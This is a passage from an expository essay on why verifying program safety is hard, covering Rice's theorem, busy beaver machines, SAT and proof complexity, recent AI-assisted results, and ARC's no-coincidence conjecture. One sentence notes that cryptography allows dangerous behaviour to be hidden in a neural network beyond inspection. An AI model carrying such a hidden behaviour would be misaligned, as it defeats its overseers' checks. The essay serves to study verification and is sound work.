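This limit is different from Rice's. An algorithm that always prints "safe" is right about Z, but it gives no reason to believe that answer. A stronger set of axioms can supply a proof: if we add "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom, for example, Z's safety follows immediately. But then we need a reason to trust the new axiom, and the enlarged theory cannot prove the safety of a program that searches it for contradictions.

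The halting problem alone shows that some safe programs have no proof of safety in ZFC, provided ZFC is consistent. Suppose every safe program had one. We could then search for a dangerous run and a ZFC proof of safety in parallel, and one of the searches would always succeed. A consistent ZFC cannot prove a dangerous program safe, because the record of a dangerous run is itself a proof that the program is dangerous. The two searches would therefore form a perfect checker, which cannot exist.

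Programs like Z can be small. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known is a Turing machine with 215 states, or 430 rules, which Vladimir Reshetnikov found on 21 October 2026. It comes with a Rocq proof written with the help of Claude, an AI model. The machine halts if and only if ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, is inconsistent. Leaving out that axiom makes no difference here, because ZF can prove that a machine runs forever whenever ZFC can.

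The first machine in the site's history, which Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built in May 2016, had 7,910 states. Stefan O'Rear reduced this to 1,919 that month, a size that *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* compares to a Python program of 100 to 200 lines. By August 2025 Andrew Wade had reached 432. Between 11 and 21 October 2026 the record fell to 335, 254, 230 and then 215, and ChatGPT helped to find two of these machines.

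A machine can use fewer states if it searches for contradictions in a simpler theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is. For the 230-state machine, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, observed that the theory seems to need just one axiom schema, a pattern that generates infinitely many axioms. Since the behaviour of every machine with up to five states is settled, the smallest machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough.

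### Does anyone need to verify arbitrary programs?

Nobody would use Z to control a missile, and many verification researchers respond to these theorems by pointing out that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs. Most real code goes through lists, counts things and copies data, and induction is usually enough to prove what it does. According to *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, people who prove programs correct also usually write the program and its proof together, and they often restrict the program severely to make the proof possible. The limit of 65,536 on x in the 32-bit example was such a restriction.

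The author can supply a safety proof with the program, and the recipient can run a proof checker, which always stops, so the recipient doesn't have to solve the halting problem either. The recipient then refuses any program that lacks a valid proof. This excludes Z and many other safe programs, but that is usually acceptable for software that can fire a missile.

Ordinary code may be less simple than it looks. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives a program of about ten lines that takes an even number greater than 2, looks for two primes that add up to it, and crashes if there are none. All its loops count down, so it always finishes, and its arithmetic is mostly subtraction. But proving that it never crashes, for numbers of any size, means proving Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to do for more than two and a half centuries. The part that tests whether a number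 is prime is simple and correct, and the difficulty appears only when the program uses it to test pairs. We can tell that this program is hard to verify only because we recognise a famous problem in it.

A designer stuck on this program would not have to settle the conjecture, though. Suppose the program is written to output LAUNCH instead of crashing. If the designer replaces LAUNCH with WAIT, the program is plainly safe and still finds the two primes whenever they exist. This works because the designer can change the program and knows what it is for. Choosing a better programming language is not enough, because if every program in some general-purpose language were easy to verify, we could verify any Python program by translating it into that language, which Rice's theorem rules out.

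When a program is found by blind search, nobody starts out knowing how it works. Researchers trying to determine how long six-state Turing machines can run before halting have had to examine every possible rule table. In June 2024 they found a machine, now called Antihydra, that nobody had designed to be difficult. Whether it halts depends on a number-theory problem resembling the Collatz conjecture. On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's list of undecided six-state machines still had 608 entries, counting equivalent machines once.

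These machines are not typical, however. There are about 6 × 10^16 ways to fill in the table of a six-state machine, although many describe the same machine with its states renumbered. Researchers have settled all but a tiny fraction of them. The search therefore shows that very small programs can be extremely hard to analyse, but not that most are. We can also learn little from it about larger programs chosen because they perform a useful task.

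Training a neural network is another kind of search. An algorithm adjusts the network's numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the training examples. Ordinary training does not favour networks whose safety has a short proof. If a proof attempt fails, the developers can retrain the network, but they may not know what to change. This makes the researchers' reply weaker for trained networks, although Rice's theorem does not show that their safety is unprovable. A network that processes an input once performs a fixed number of operations and always stops, so the halting problem arises only if it runs in a loop with unlimited memory.

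Although no method works for every program, a language model that has to produce a program together with a proof can revise the program whenever the proof fails, just as a human programmer can. The recipient needs to trust only the specification and the proof checker, and doesn't have to know how the model produced the program or the proof.

### Three ways round the theorem

One way round Rice's theorem is to let the analyser answer "unknown". Suppose a loop halves x if x is even and adds 1 if it is odd. An analyser that tracks only whether x is even or odd can prove that x is always even just before the halving. It can therefore prove that a program never launches if it launches only when x is odd at that point. If the program instead launches when x equals 1,000 at that point, the analyser has to answer "unknown", because it doesn't track the exact value of x.

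Better analysers return "unknown" less often, but a sound analyser that always stops must leave infinitely many safe programs unproved. If it left only finitely many unproved, we could add a list of those programs to it and obtain a perfect checker, which cannot exist.

Another approach is to restrict the language. In total languages, every loop or repeated call must come with a quantity that counts down, so every program stops. Even so, no method can decide whether each of these programs is safe. Take any P and w again, and let Q accept a whole number n as input. Q runs P on w for at most n steps, then outputs LAUNCH if P has stopped and WAIT if it hasn't. Q always stops, and it outputs LAUNCH for some n if and only if P halts on w. A perfect checker for total programs would therefore solve the halting problem for all programs.

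*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* adds that we can make any program total by limiting each loop to 2^100 passes. At a billion passes a second, a loop would take about 40 trillion years to reach this limit, so the change would make no difference in practice.

More severe restrictions do help. If a program's only unlimited memory is a stack, from which it can read and remove only the top item, algorithms can decide which states it can reach, even if it has infinitely many possible states. But adding one apparently harmless feature to a restricted language can bring the halting problem back. For example, if two of these stack programs can communicate, they can do everything a Turing machine can, because one stack can hold the part of the tape to the left of the machine's current position and the other can hold the part to the right.

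The remaining way to avoid the problem is to limit the memory. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that his theoretical arguments had required infinite memory, which no real computer has. A program with limited memory has finitely many states, so a model checker must eventually finish, though this may take far too long to be practical.

A memory limit also removes the obstacle to proving Z safe. On a machine with a fixed amount of memory, Z eventually runs out of room for longer proofs. If it then stops without having launched, the complete record of its run is a proof, valid in ZFC, that this version of Z never launches, although the record might be too long to write down.

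## Why is the problem hard even when memory is finite?

A program with s bits of memory has at most 2^s states. A model checker could in principle visit them all, but even a tiny memory allows far too many. One hundred bytes, enough to store a short sentence, are 800 bits and allow 2^800 states, or about 7 × 10^240. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that checked a billion states a second, the work would still take about 2 × 10^144 years. Researchers call this exponential growth in the number of states "state explosion".

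Many programs reach only a small fraction of their possible states. The 32-bit program with x and y has 64 bits of memory, or about 1.8 × 10^19 possible states, but it launches after 65,536 steps. A program that reads new input at every step can reach far more states, and that number isn't known before checking starts.

*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* adapts the halting argument to show that no checker can predict what every program will do without following it step by step. Suppose H could always determine, in at most n − 2 steps, whether a program halts within n steps. As before, a program G could then run H on G's own text and do the opposite of what H predicts. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a rigorous theorem of this kind in 1965.

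The essay concludes that checking a program takes, in the worst case, at least as many steps as the program has states. Its argument doesn't prove this for programs with little memory, because G has to run H, and H may need much more memory than G has. Researchers have not proved that the number of steps needed to check programs with s bits of memory must grow like 2^s. The main evidence that it grows very fast is that a quick method of checking would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a quick method.

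### Turning the program into a circuit

Those other problems are easiest to compare with a program that reads n bits and stops after a fixed number of steps. We can unroll it into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with n input bits and one output bit, which is 1 for LAUNCH and 0 for WAIT. The program is safe if no input makes the output 1.

If some input causes a launch, that input is itself a short certificate, which anyone can check by running it through the gates once. The question of whether such an input exists is therefore in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that are short and quick to check. Here "short" and "quick" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

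In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that this kind of question is NP-complete, so we can efficiently translate every other problem in NP into it. The translation works because the procedure for checking a certificate is itself a program, which we can unroll into a circuit that takes the certificate as input. For example, to find out whether three colours are enough for a map, we build a circuit that outputs LAUNCH if its input is a valid colouring with three colours. If we had a quick method for finding inputs that make a circuit output LAUNCH, we could also use it to colour maps, schedule factories and fill in Sudoku grids quickly.

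"No input launches" is the opposite question. It belongs to coNP, where "no" answers have short certificates, in this case an input that launches. It is coNP-complete for the same reason. Nothing equally simple proves that a circuit is safe. The program with the squares had a four-case proof only because of a convenient property of remainders on division by 4.

SAT solvers usually take formulas instead of circuits. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use a standard translation that adds one variable for the output of each gate. For a gate that computes z = x OR y, it adds three conditions, called clauses:

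(¬x ∨ z),  (¬y ∨ z),  (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z)

One more clause requires the circuit's output to be 1. Some input causes a launch exactly when some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true. Each clause has at most three variables, and deciding whether such a formula has a solution is the 3-SAT problem. The formula has a variable for every gate as well as every input, which matters for what the newest algorithms can do for circuits.

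### Safe circuits without short proofs

In the 1970s, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow studied whether a cleverer way of writing proofs could provide a short proof for every safe circuit. They defined a proof system as any way of writing proofs that a computer can check quickly and that can prove every true statement and no false ones. A complete table of a circuit's outputs qualifies, although it has 2^n rows for a circuit with n input bits.

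Call a circuit safe if no input makes it output the dangerous value. Suppose that in some proof system every safe circuit had a proof of safety no longer than the cube of the circuit's size. Deciding whether a circuit is safe is a coNP-complete problem, and these short proofs would put it in NP, so NP would equal coNP. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ. If they do, every proof system leaves infinitely many safe circuits without a short proof, whichever polynomial defines "short". Adding the safety of one such circuit as an axiom gives that circuit a short proof but still leaves infinitely many others without one.

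A proof that the program is safe may be too long to write down, as well as hard to find. Even someone who always guessed the right next step couldn't finish writing a proof with 10^100 lines. A short proof, if one exists, may still take an enormous search to find.

For one widely used proof system, this difficulty can be shown without assuming that NP and coNP differ. Take a circuit with 10,100 input bits, one for each pairing of 101 pigeons with 100 holes. It outputs LAUNCH if every pigeon has a hole and no two pigeons share one. The circuit is obviously safe, because there are more pigeons than holes. The condition for LAUNCH, written as a formula, has 505,101 clauses: 101 require each pigeon to have a hole, and 505,000 forbid a particular pair of pigeons from sharing a particular hole.

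The proof system, resolution, has a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A proof that a formula has no solution ends with the empty clause, which no values can make true. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle must grow exponentially with the number of holes. Resolution has no short way to express the counting argument that a person would use.

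Cook had shown in 1976 that the pigeonhole principle has short proofs if we add a rule that lets us introduce new variables as abbreviations. With these variables, the proof can turn a supposed arrangement of 101 pigeons in 100 holes into one of 100 pigeons in 99 holes, and so on down to two pigeons in one hole. The bookkeeping variables that Ding and colleagues let their language model add to chip designs can help for the same reason. A statement that has only long proofs in one system may therefore have short ones in another, and proving that NP ≠ coNP would mean proving a result like Haken's for every proof system.

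A 2016 calculation by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek shows how large a proof about a finite problem can be. They asked whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to N in two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for N = 7,824, and the certificate is a list of colours that fits in less than a kilobyte. It becomes impossible at N = 7,825, and their solver's proof of this took up about 200 terabytes. That is still far shorter than a check of all 2^7825 colourings, which would have been infeasible. There may be a much shorter proof that nobody has found.

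### Programs that keep running

Programs that run indefinitely are harder still, because even a dangerous program may have no short proof that it is dangerous. Suppose a program has an 800-bit counter that starts at zero and goes up by 1 whenever the program reads a 1, and the program outputs LAUNCH when the counter is full. Its shortest dangerous run has 2^800 − 1 steps. This program is simple enough that a reader can see the danger without running it, but for other programs the only evidence may be a run of that length.

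Deciding whether a compactly described program can reach a dangerous state is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. Polynomial memory is enough here because of a method Walter Savitch found in 1970, which searches for a run without storing it. Suppose each state takes 100 bytes, so there are 2^800 possible states. To check whether state A leads to state B within 2^800 steps, the method tries every state M as a midpoint and checks whether A leads to M and M leads to B within 2^799 steps each. It splits each of these checks in the same way, and the second reuses the memory from the first. There are 800 levels of splitting and each level stores only a few states, so a few hundred kilobytes are enough. However, the method takes far longer than listing all 2^800 states would.

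PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, and researchers believe that it is larger than either. For a related reason, most also expect that some safe programs have no short inductive invariant. Checking a given invariant is a coNP problem, since a single state that fails one of the three checks is enough to refute it. If every safe program had a short invariant, a program would be safe exactly when some short condition passes the three checks for all states. Every problem in PSPACE could then be stated in this relatively simple form, and most researchers think that is not the case.

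### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness doesn't determine how slow the best algorithm for 3-SAT has to be. Trying every assignment to n variables takes about 2^n steps. The consultant John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618^n. For 100 variables, this reduces the number of steps from 1.3 × 10^30 to about 8 × 10^20. Later algorithms lowered the base further, but the exponent remained proportional to n.

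In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which exponential time is unavoidable for 3-SAT: for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves it in O(2^(εn)) time. Researchers have used ETH to derive hundreds of results about how slow other algorithms must be.

In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October, without human input, and a Lean proof confirms the result. OpenAI announced its own refutation ten days later. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but either bound is enough to refute ETH. Both companies' algorithms count all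 the solutions of a formula, in time

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The ratio of this exponent to n approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below εn for every positive ε. But the ratio shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant hidden in the O were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, a formula with a million variables would take about 2^967,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000.

The real constants are much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The main version needs at least 2^(10^10) variables. A second version, in an appendix, achieves the bound above but still tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could ever store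 an input large enough for the new method to begin.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains why Anthropic's algorithm also needs enormous inputs. The algorithm rewrites the count of solutions as a sum over a network, merges groups of nodes, and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each extra level of recursion multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2 but squares the number of nodes required. Halving the exponent takes two levels, so it raises the required number of nodes to the fourth power.

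Majdoddin estimates that the published algorithm would overtake the best older ones on general 3-SAT only at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. His improvements lowered this to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). He also proved that, in a simplified model of the running time, no algorithm in a class that includes all the known constructions of this kind can beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, so a practical algorithm would need a different idea.

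### Which arguments for hardness survive

The refutation invalidates every argument that relied on ETH to show that some problem takes exponential time. It also limits how long proofs need to be. The record of a run that counts zero solutions proves that there are none, so every 3-SAT formula without a solution has a proof whose length grows more slowly than 2^(εn) for every ε > 0, although this bound is still far more than polynomial.

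Many of the lost results need only a slight adjustment. Brunner and colleagues return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Applied to 3-SAT, it states that no algorithm runs in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) time for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because n log log n / √(log n) eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε. Under this hypothesis, a typical result that ruled out 2^o(√n) time under ETH rules out 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)) time. However, the hypothesis is too weak to distinguish times that differ by a logarithmic factor in the exponent, such as 2^k and 2^(k log k).

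*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the new algorithms give faster methods for some network problems, but it is unclear whether they do so when the chosen points must be connected. A natural way to express this requirement as a formula uses about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n cancels the gain.

Circuits have a worse version of this problem because every gate adds a variable. Suppose a circuit reads two 64-bit numbers and has 100,000 gates. Exhaustive search tries 2^128 inputs, but the formula has 100,128 variables, so the new bound would allow about 2^99,600 steps even if its hidden constant were 1. The algorithms also have not refuted a related hypothesis that, for any constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve formulas with clauses of unlimited length in 2^((1−ε)n) time, apart from a factor polynomial in the number of clauses.

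The completeness theorems and Haken's result do not depend on ETH, so they still hold. Cook and Reckhow's argument depends only on whether NP and coNP differ.

### P versus NP in late 2026

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If P = NP, a computer could determine in polynomial time whether a circuit has a launching input, and find one if it does. NP would then equal coNP, and every safe circuit would have a short proof of its safety. The algorithm might still take something like n^100 steps, which would make it useless in practice.

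Whether P = NP was still an open question on 28 November 2026, when *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. Nobody had proved NP ≠ coNP either, since that would imply P ≠ NP. P might differ from NP even if NP = coNP. Every safe circuit would then have a short proof of its safety, but finding that proof could be infeasible.

Four days earlier, Anthropic had released a Lean-verified proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI had published its own proof within hours. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) called the theorem the year's most important result in the field. It concerns circuits that build polynomials by addition and multiplication. One such polynomial is the permanent of an n × n table of numbers, which adds the same products as the determinant without the minus signs. Anthropic proved that computing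 the permanent takes 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) operations, more than any polynomial in n.

This doesn't settle the question for circuits that work on bits. An algebraic circuit has to produce exactly the right polynomial, while a circuit on bits only has to give the right answer for zeros and ones, and can use shortcuts that an algebraic circuit can't. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, quotes the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade as saying that P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was more optimistic, and according to Basu and Sabin, he wrote that week that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

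### Why solvers often succeed anyway

The theorems on completeness concern the hardest instances, but engineers routinely use SAT solvers to solve industrial formulas with millions of variables. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) even suggests that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the good consequences of P = NP, though the mathematical question remains open.

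Modern solvers make a guess, work out what follows from it, and learn from contradictions. Take the clauses

(a ∨ b),  (¬b ∨ c),  (¬b ∨ ¬c).

If the solver guesses that a is false, the first clause forces b to be true. The second clause then requires c to be true, and the third requires c to be false. The solver traces the contradiction back to the guess and adds a new clause, "a", which rules out the half of all assignments in which a is false. In a large formula, a learned clause can rule out a vast number of assignments without the solver having to try them.

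Each learned clause follows from earlier ones by resolution. Here the last two clauses give ¬b, which together with the first gives a. So if the solver finds that no solution exists, its learned clauses contain a resolution proof. Haken's theorem applies to that proof, so a basic solver takes exponential time on the pigeonhole formulas even if it always makes the best possible guess. Such a solver can handle an industrial formula quickly only if a reasonably short resolution proof exists.

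Several features of real designs make such proofs more likely. Most variables in a formula from a circuit represent gates, and their values follow automatically once the solver has set the inputs, so a formula with a million variables may leave only a few hundred free choices. Often a few of those choices determine most of the rest, as when a single bit selects a chip's mode and switches off everything belonging to the other modes. Large parts of a design may also have no effect on the LAUNCH output, and the tool can delete them before it starts.

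A circuit is also easier to check if its parts have few connections with one another. In a circuit that adds two numbers, each column receives only a carry from the column before it, as in the sum Turing used as an example in 1949. Two 1,000-bit numbers give 2^2000 possible inputs. But a method that works through the columns in order only has to store what is possible when the carry is 0 and what is possible when it is 1, so the work grows in proportion to the number of columns. If w bits passed between neighbouring columns instead of one, the method would have to store up to 2^w cases at each column, which is practical for w = 10 but not for w = 100.

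The form of the clauses can also make a problem easy. Algorithms can solve a formula in polynomial time if no clause mentions more than two variables, or if every clause has the form "if these things are true, then that is true". In the second case, an algorithm only has to start from the known facts and keep adding their consequences. Industrial formulas rarely consist entirely of such clauses, but large parts of them may take one of these forms after a solver guesses the values of a few variables.

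Industrial formulas tend to divide into clusters of variables with few clauses between them, and solvers tend to be faster on formulas with this structure. But clustering doesn't fully explain their speed. In 2016, Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved that randomly generated formulas with strong clusters can still require exponentially long resolution proofs. Nobody has a quick test that reliably predicts how long a solver will take on a new formula, so engineers usually run the solver with a time limit.

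The solvers probably succeed partly because human designers divide a system into parts that they can understand separately, and a solver can exploit the same divisions. Multiplication circuits are an exception, because almost every bit of one number interacts with almost every bit of the other. An ordinary SAT solver can fail to prove that two differently built multipliers always agree, even at sizes where comparing two adders is trivial. Designers don't divide neural networks into parts in this way, and the corresponding question for these networks is also NP-hard. Cryptographers deliberately build hash functions so that every output bit depends on every input bit in a complicated way.

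## Why is it hard to rule out a dangerous coincidence?

A hash function turns an input into a random-looking string of bits of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 256 bits. Suppose we toss a coin 256 times and write the results into a program as a constant, t. The program reads a 128-bit input x, computes SHA-256(x), and outputs LAUNCH if the result equals t and WAIT otherwise.

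This program is almost certainly safe. Each input has a chance of 2^−256 of hashing to t, so the expected number of inputs that launch is

2^128 × 2^−256 = 2^−128,

or about 3 × 10^−39. The calculation is rigorous and assumes nothing about SHA-256, because the coins were equally likely to produce any value. But it is a statement about the coins. It proves that nearly every choice of t makes the program safe, without proving it for the t that we actually got. For that, no known proof is much shorter than hashing all 2^128 inputs.

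A shorter proof would need to use some regularity, as the proof about the squares used remainders on division by 4. SHA-256 mixes eight 32-bit words in 64 rounds of additions, rotations and bitwise operations, and its designers tried to avoid any regularity. After a few rounds, an interval analyser can show only that each word lies between 0 and 2^32 − 1, which is true of any 32-bit word, so it raises a false alarm.

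If we had set t to 256 zeros instead of tossing coins, even the estimate would require assuming that SHA-256 has no special connection with zero. Nobody knows of such a connection, or how to prove that there is none. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, claims more generally that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. Its examples include hash functions, the digits of π, the Collatz conjecture and the spread of a gas through a room.

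### The digits of π

A number is normal if each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion in the long run, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on for longer blocks. Mathematicians widely believe that π is normal. Suppose a program computes the digits of π and outputs LAUNCH if, at any point after the first million, more than 11% of the digits so far are 3s. Of the first million digits, 100,229 are 3s. If the digits behave like rolls of a fair ten-sided die, the chance that the program ever outputs LAUNCH is below 10^−230. Yet nobody has proved that it never will, or even that the digit 3 appears infinitely often in π.

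*Irrationality exponent of π* (Cook, 2026) describes a proof of a weaker kind of typical behaviour, which OpenAI published in autumn 2026. The irrationality exponent measures how closely fractions can approximate a number, and for π it is 2, as for almost all real numbers. This means that, for any ε > 0, only finitely many fractions p/q lie within 1/q^(2+ε) of π. So, far enough along, π cannot contain a run of zeros much longer than all the digits before it. But some numbers written entirely with 0s and 1s also have exponent 2, so the theorem doesn't show that 3s keep appearing in π. In late 2026 it was still unknown whether π is normal.

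### The Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. The sequence from 27 climbs as high as 9,232 but reaches 1 after 111 steps. Computers have checked more than 10^20 starting numbers without finding an exception.

There is a simple informal argument that sequences should fall. Tripling an odd number and adding 1 gives an even number. Half of all even numbers are divisible by 4, a quarter by 8, and so on, so on average two halvings follow each tripling. Each odd number in the sequence is therefore typically about 3/4 of the previous one. A proof would also have to rule out a rare starting number whose sequence always has too few halvings to fall, and one whose sequence eventually returns to it. We could write a program that launches if a sequence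 starting above 4 ever returns to its starting number. This program is safe if the conjecture is true.

In September 2026 Lech Mazur proved, with a Lean formalisation, that a positive fraction of all starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. According to ProofAtlas, a site for mathematics done by AI agents, earlier results covered only a vanishing share of all numbers. The new theorem still doesn't cover the rest, and a single exception among them would be enough to trigger a launch. The full Collatz conjecture was still open that November, when *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) quoted Paul Erdős's remark that "mathematics may not be ready for such problems".

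John Conway showed in 1972 that no algorithm can decide, for every rule of this type and every starting number, whether the sequence reaches 1. He considered rules that multiply n by a fraction, chosen according to the remainder when n is divided by some fixed number. These rules can imitate any program by storing its counters as exponents of primes. For example, 2^a × 3^b stores two counters, a and b. Multiplying it by 3/2 takes 1 from a and adds 1 to b, and the number is even exactly when a is above zero. Collatz's rule is only one of these, so it may still have a proof.

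### Antihydra

Nobody knows whether the six-state Turing machine Antihydra ever halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reduces its behaviour to two variables, which start at h = 8 and c = 0. At each step, c goes up by 2 if h is even and down by 1 if h is odd, and then h grows by half its value, rounded down. The values of h begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90. Suppose the machine outputs LAUNCH when it halts, which it does if c ever reaches −1. This happens when more than two-thirds of the values of h so far have been odd.

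If odd and even values came up like heads and tails, c would rise by half a unit per step on average. Let q be the chance that c ever drops to 1 below its current value. Either it does so at the next step, or it rises by 2 and must then make up three such drops, so

q = ½ + ½q³.

The relevant solution is q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Reaching −1 from c takes c + 1 drops, so the chance of a launch is q^(c+1). At the start, when c = 0, that is 62%. But researchers have simulated 2^38 steps, by which point c exceeds 2^37 and the estimated chance is below 3 × 10^−28,723,042,565.

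The values of h are not random, though, and nobody can prove that they are close enough to random. Even a very crude result would be enough, because the machine is safe as long as odd values never make up more than two-thirds of the values so far, and the coin-toss model predicts half. The nth value is, up to rounding, a constant times (3/2)^n, and mathematicians have been stuck for decades on closely related questions about powers of 3/2. *Why busy beaver hunters fear the Antihydra* reports that researchers don't expect to find the longest running time of a six-state machine any time soon, because they would first have to understand this machine. The problem was still unsolved at the start of November 2026.

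Informal arguments don't always give such a clear answer. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, another unsolved six-state machine has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of settling into a repeating pattern.

Even when a proof of this kind exists, it can be enormous. Label each whole number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that, for any ε > 0, the absolute value of the sum of the first N labels eventually stays below N^(1/2+ε), much as it would if the labels had been chosen by coin tosses. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the hypothesis he had produced with Claude. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that the Lean version is 17 million lines long and that Alpöge's attempt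 at a readable version passed 250,000 pages.

### What a proof has to bound

Suppose a program checks 10,000 yes-or-no features of a 128-bit input. It adds 1 to a total for each yes, subtracts 1 for each no, and launches if the total exceeds 5,000. Each feature is a yes for exactly half of all inputs. If the features are unrelated, the total is usually within a few hundred of zero, and the chance that a random input causes a launch is below 10^−540. Across all 2^128 possible inputs, the expected number of launches is below 10^−500.

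We cannot assume in a proof that the features are unrelated. If we know nothing about how they interact, we have to allow for an input on which all 10,000 are yes. Proving that the two features are independent in each of the 49,995,000 pairs shows only that at most one input in 2,500 launches. Proving independence for every group of four, of which there are roughly 4 × 10^14, lowers this limit to about one in two million, which still allows 10^32 launching inputs. The proof has to limit the combined effect of all these interactions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the program's purpose.

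ARC gives an example from a neural network that recognises images. One neuron detects curves, and a later neuron relies on it. Any proof about the later neuron's behaviour would have to show that no other neuron cancels the curve detector's signal. Researchers who study such networks usually assume that none does until they find one. ARC wants to turn this habit into a systematic way of estimating behaviour, using heuristic explanations that people can revise when they discover more structure.

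The assumption can fail by accident or by design. Cryptographic theory shows that someone can hide a dangerous behaviour so well that we should not expect inspection to find it, as Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) note in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*.

### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked why his colleagues are so confident about statements they cannot prove, such as that the digits of π are evenly distributed. His answer for π is that there is no sign of a reason for the digits to be uneven, and that unevenness without a reason would be an outrageous coincidence. He proposed the general principle that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it, though the reason doesn't have to be a proof.

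Prime numbers provide an example. Every prime except 2 leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and as we count upward, the primes with remainder 3 outnumber those with remainder 1 most of the time. This happens because the two remainders naturally balance when we count prime powers as well as primes, with suitable weights. The square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so there have to be slightly fewer primes with remainder 1 to compensate. This explains the pattern, but the known proof that it persists assumes more than the Riemann hypothesis.

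Some coincidences happen for no reason. For example, π has six 9s in a row starting at the 762nd decimal place, and the chance of such a run appearing so early was less than one in a thousand. But people could have noticed hundreds of other patterns. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, suggests accounting for this by using the length of a pattern's description. Ten bits can describe about a thousand patterns, so if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten should occur for no reason. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more frequent or extreme than we would expect from such a count.

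We should expect the hash program to be safe from the numbers of inputs and hashes, so its safety is not a coincidence in this sense, though a launching input would be. The principle therefore helps to explain why we feel sure that the program is safe, but it doesn't imply that a short proof exists.

### The computational version

Eric Neyman of ARC turned the principle into an exact conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

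There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If C shuffled all strings of 3n bits at random, each of these inputs would have a chance of 2^−n of producing an output that ends in n zeros. We would expect 2^n such cases, and the chance of having none is about

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 20, this probability is about 10^−455,000. Neyman suggests a kind of random circuit with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so we wouldn't expect even one of them to have property P by luck. Some do have it, and the reason can be obvious. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because its output ends in n ones whenever its input ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that every other circuit with P has a reason too.

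To make this exact, Neyman conjectures that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. V receives a circuit and a string of bits called advice, which is meant to describe the relevant structure. It has to meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice makes V accept.

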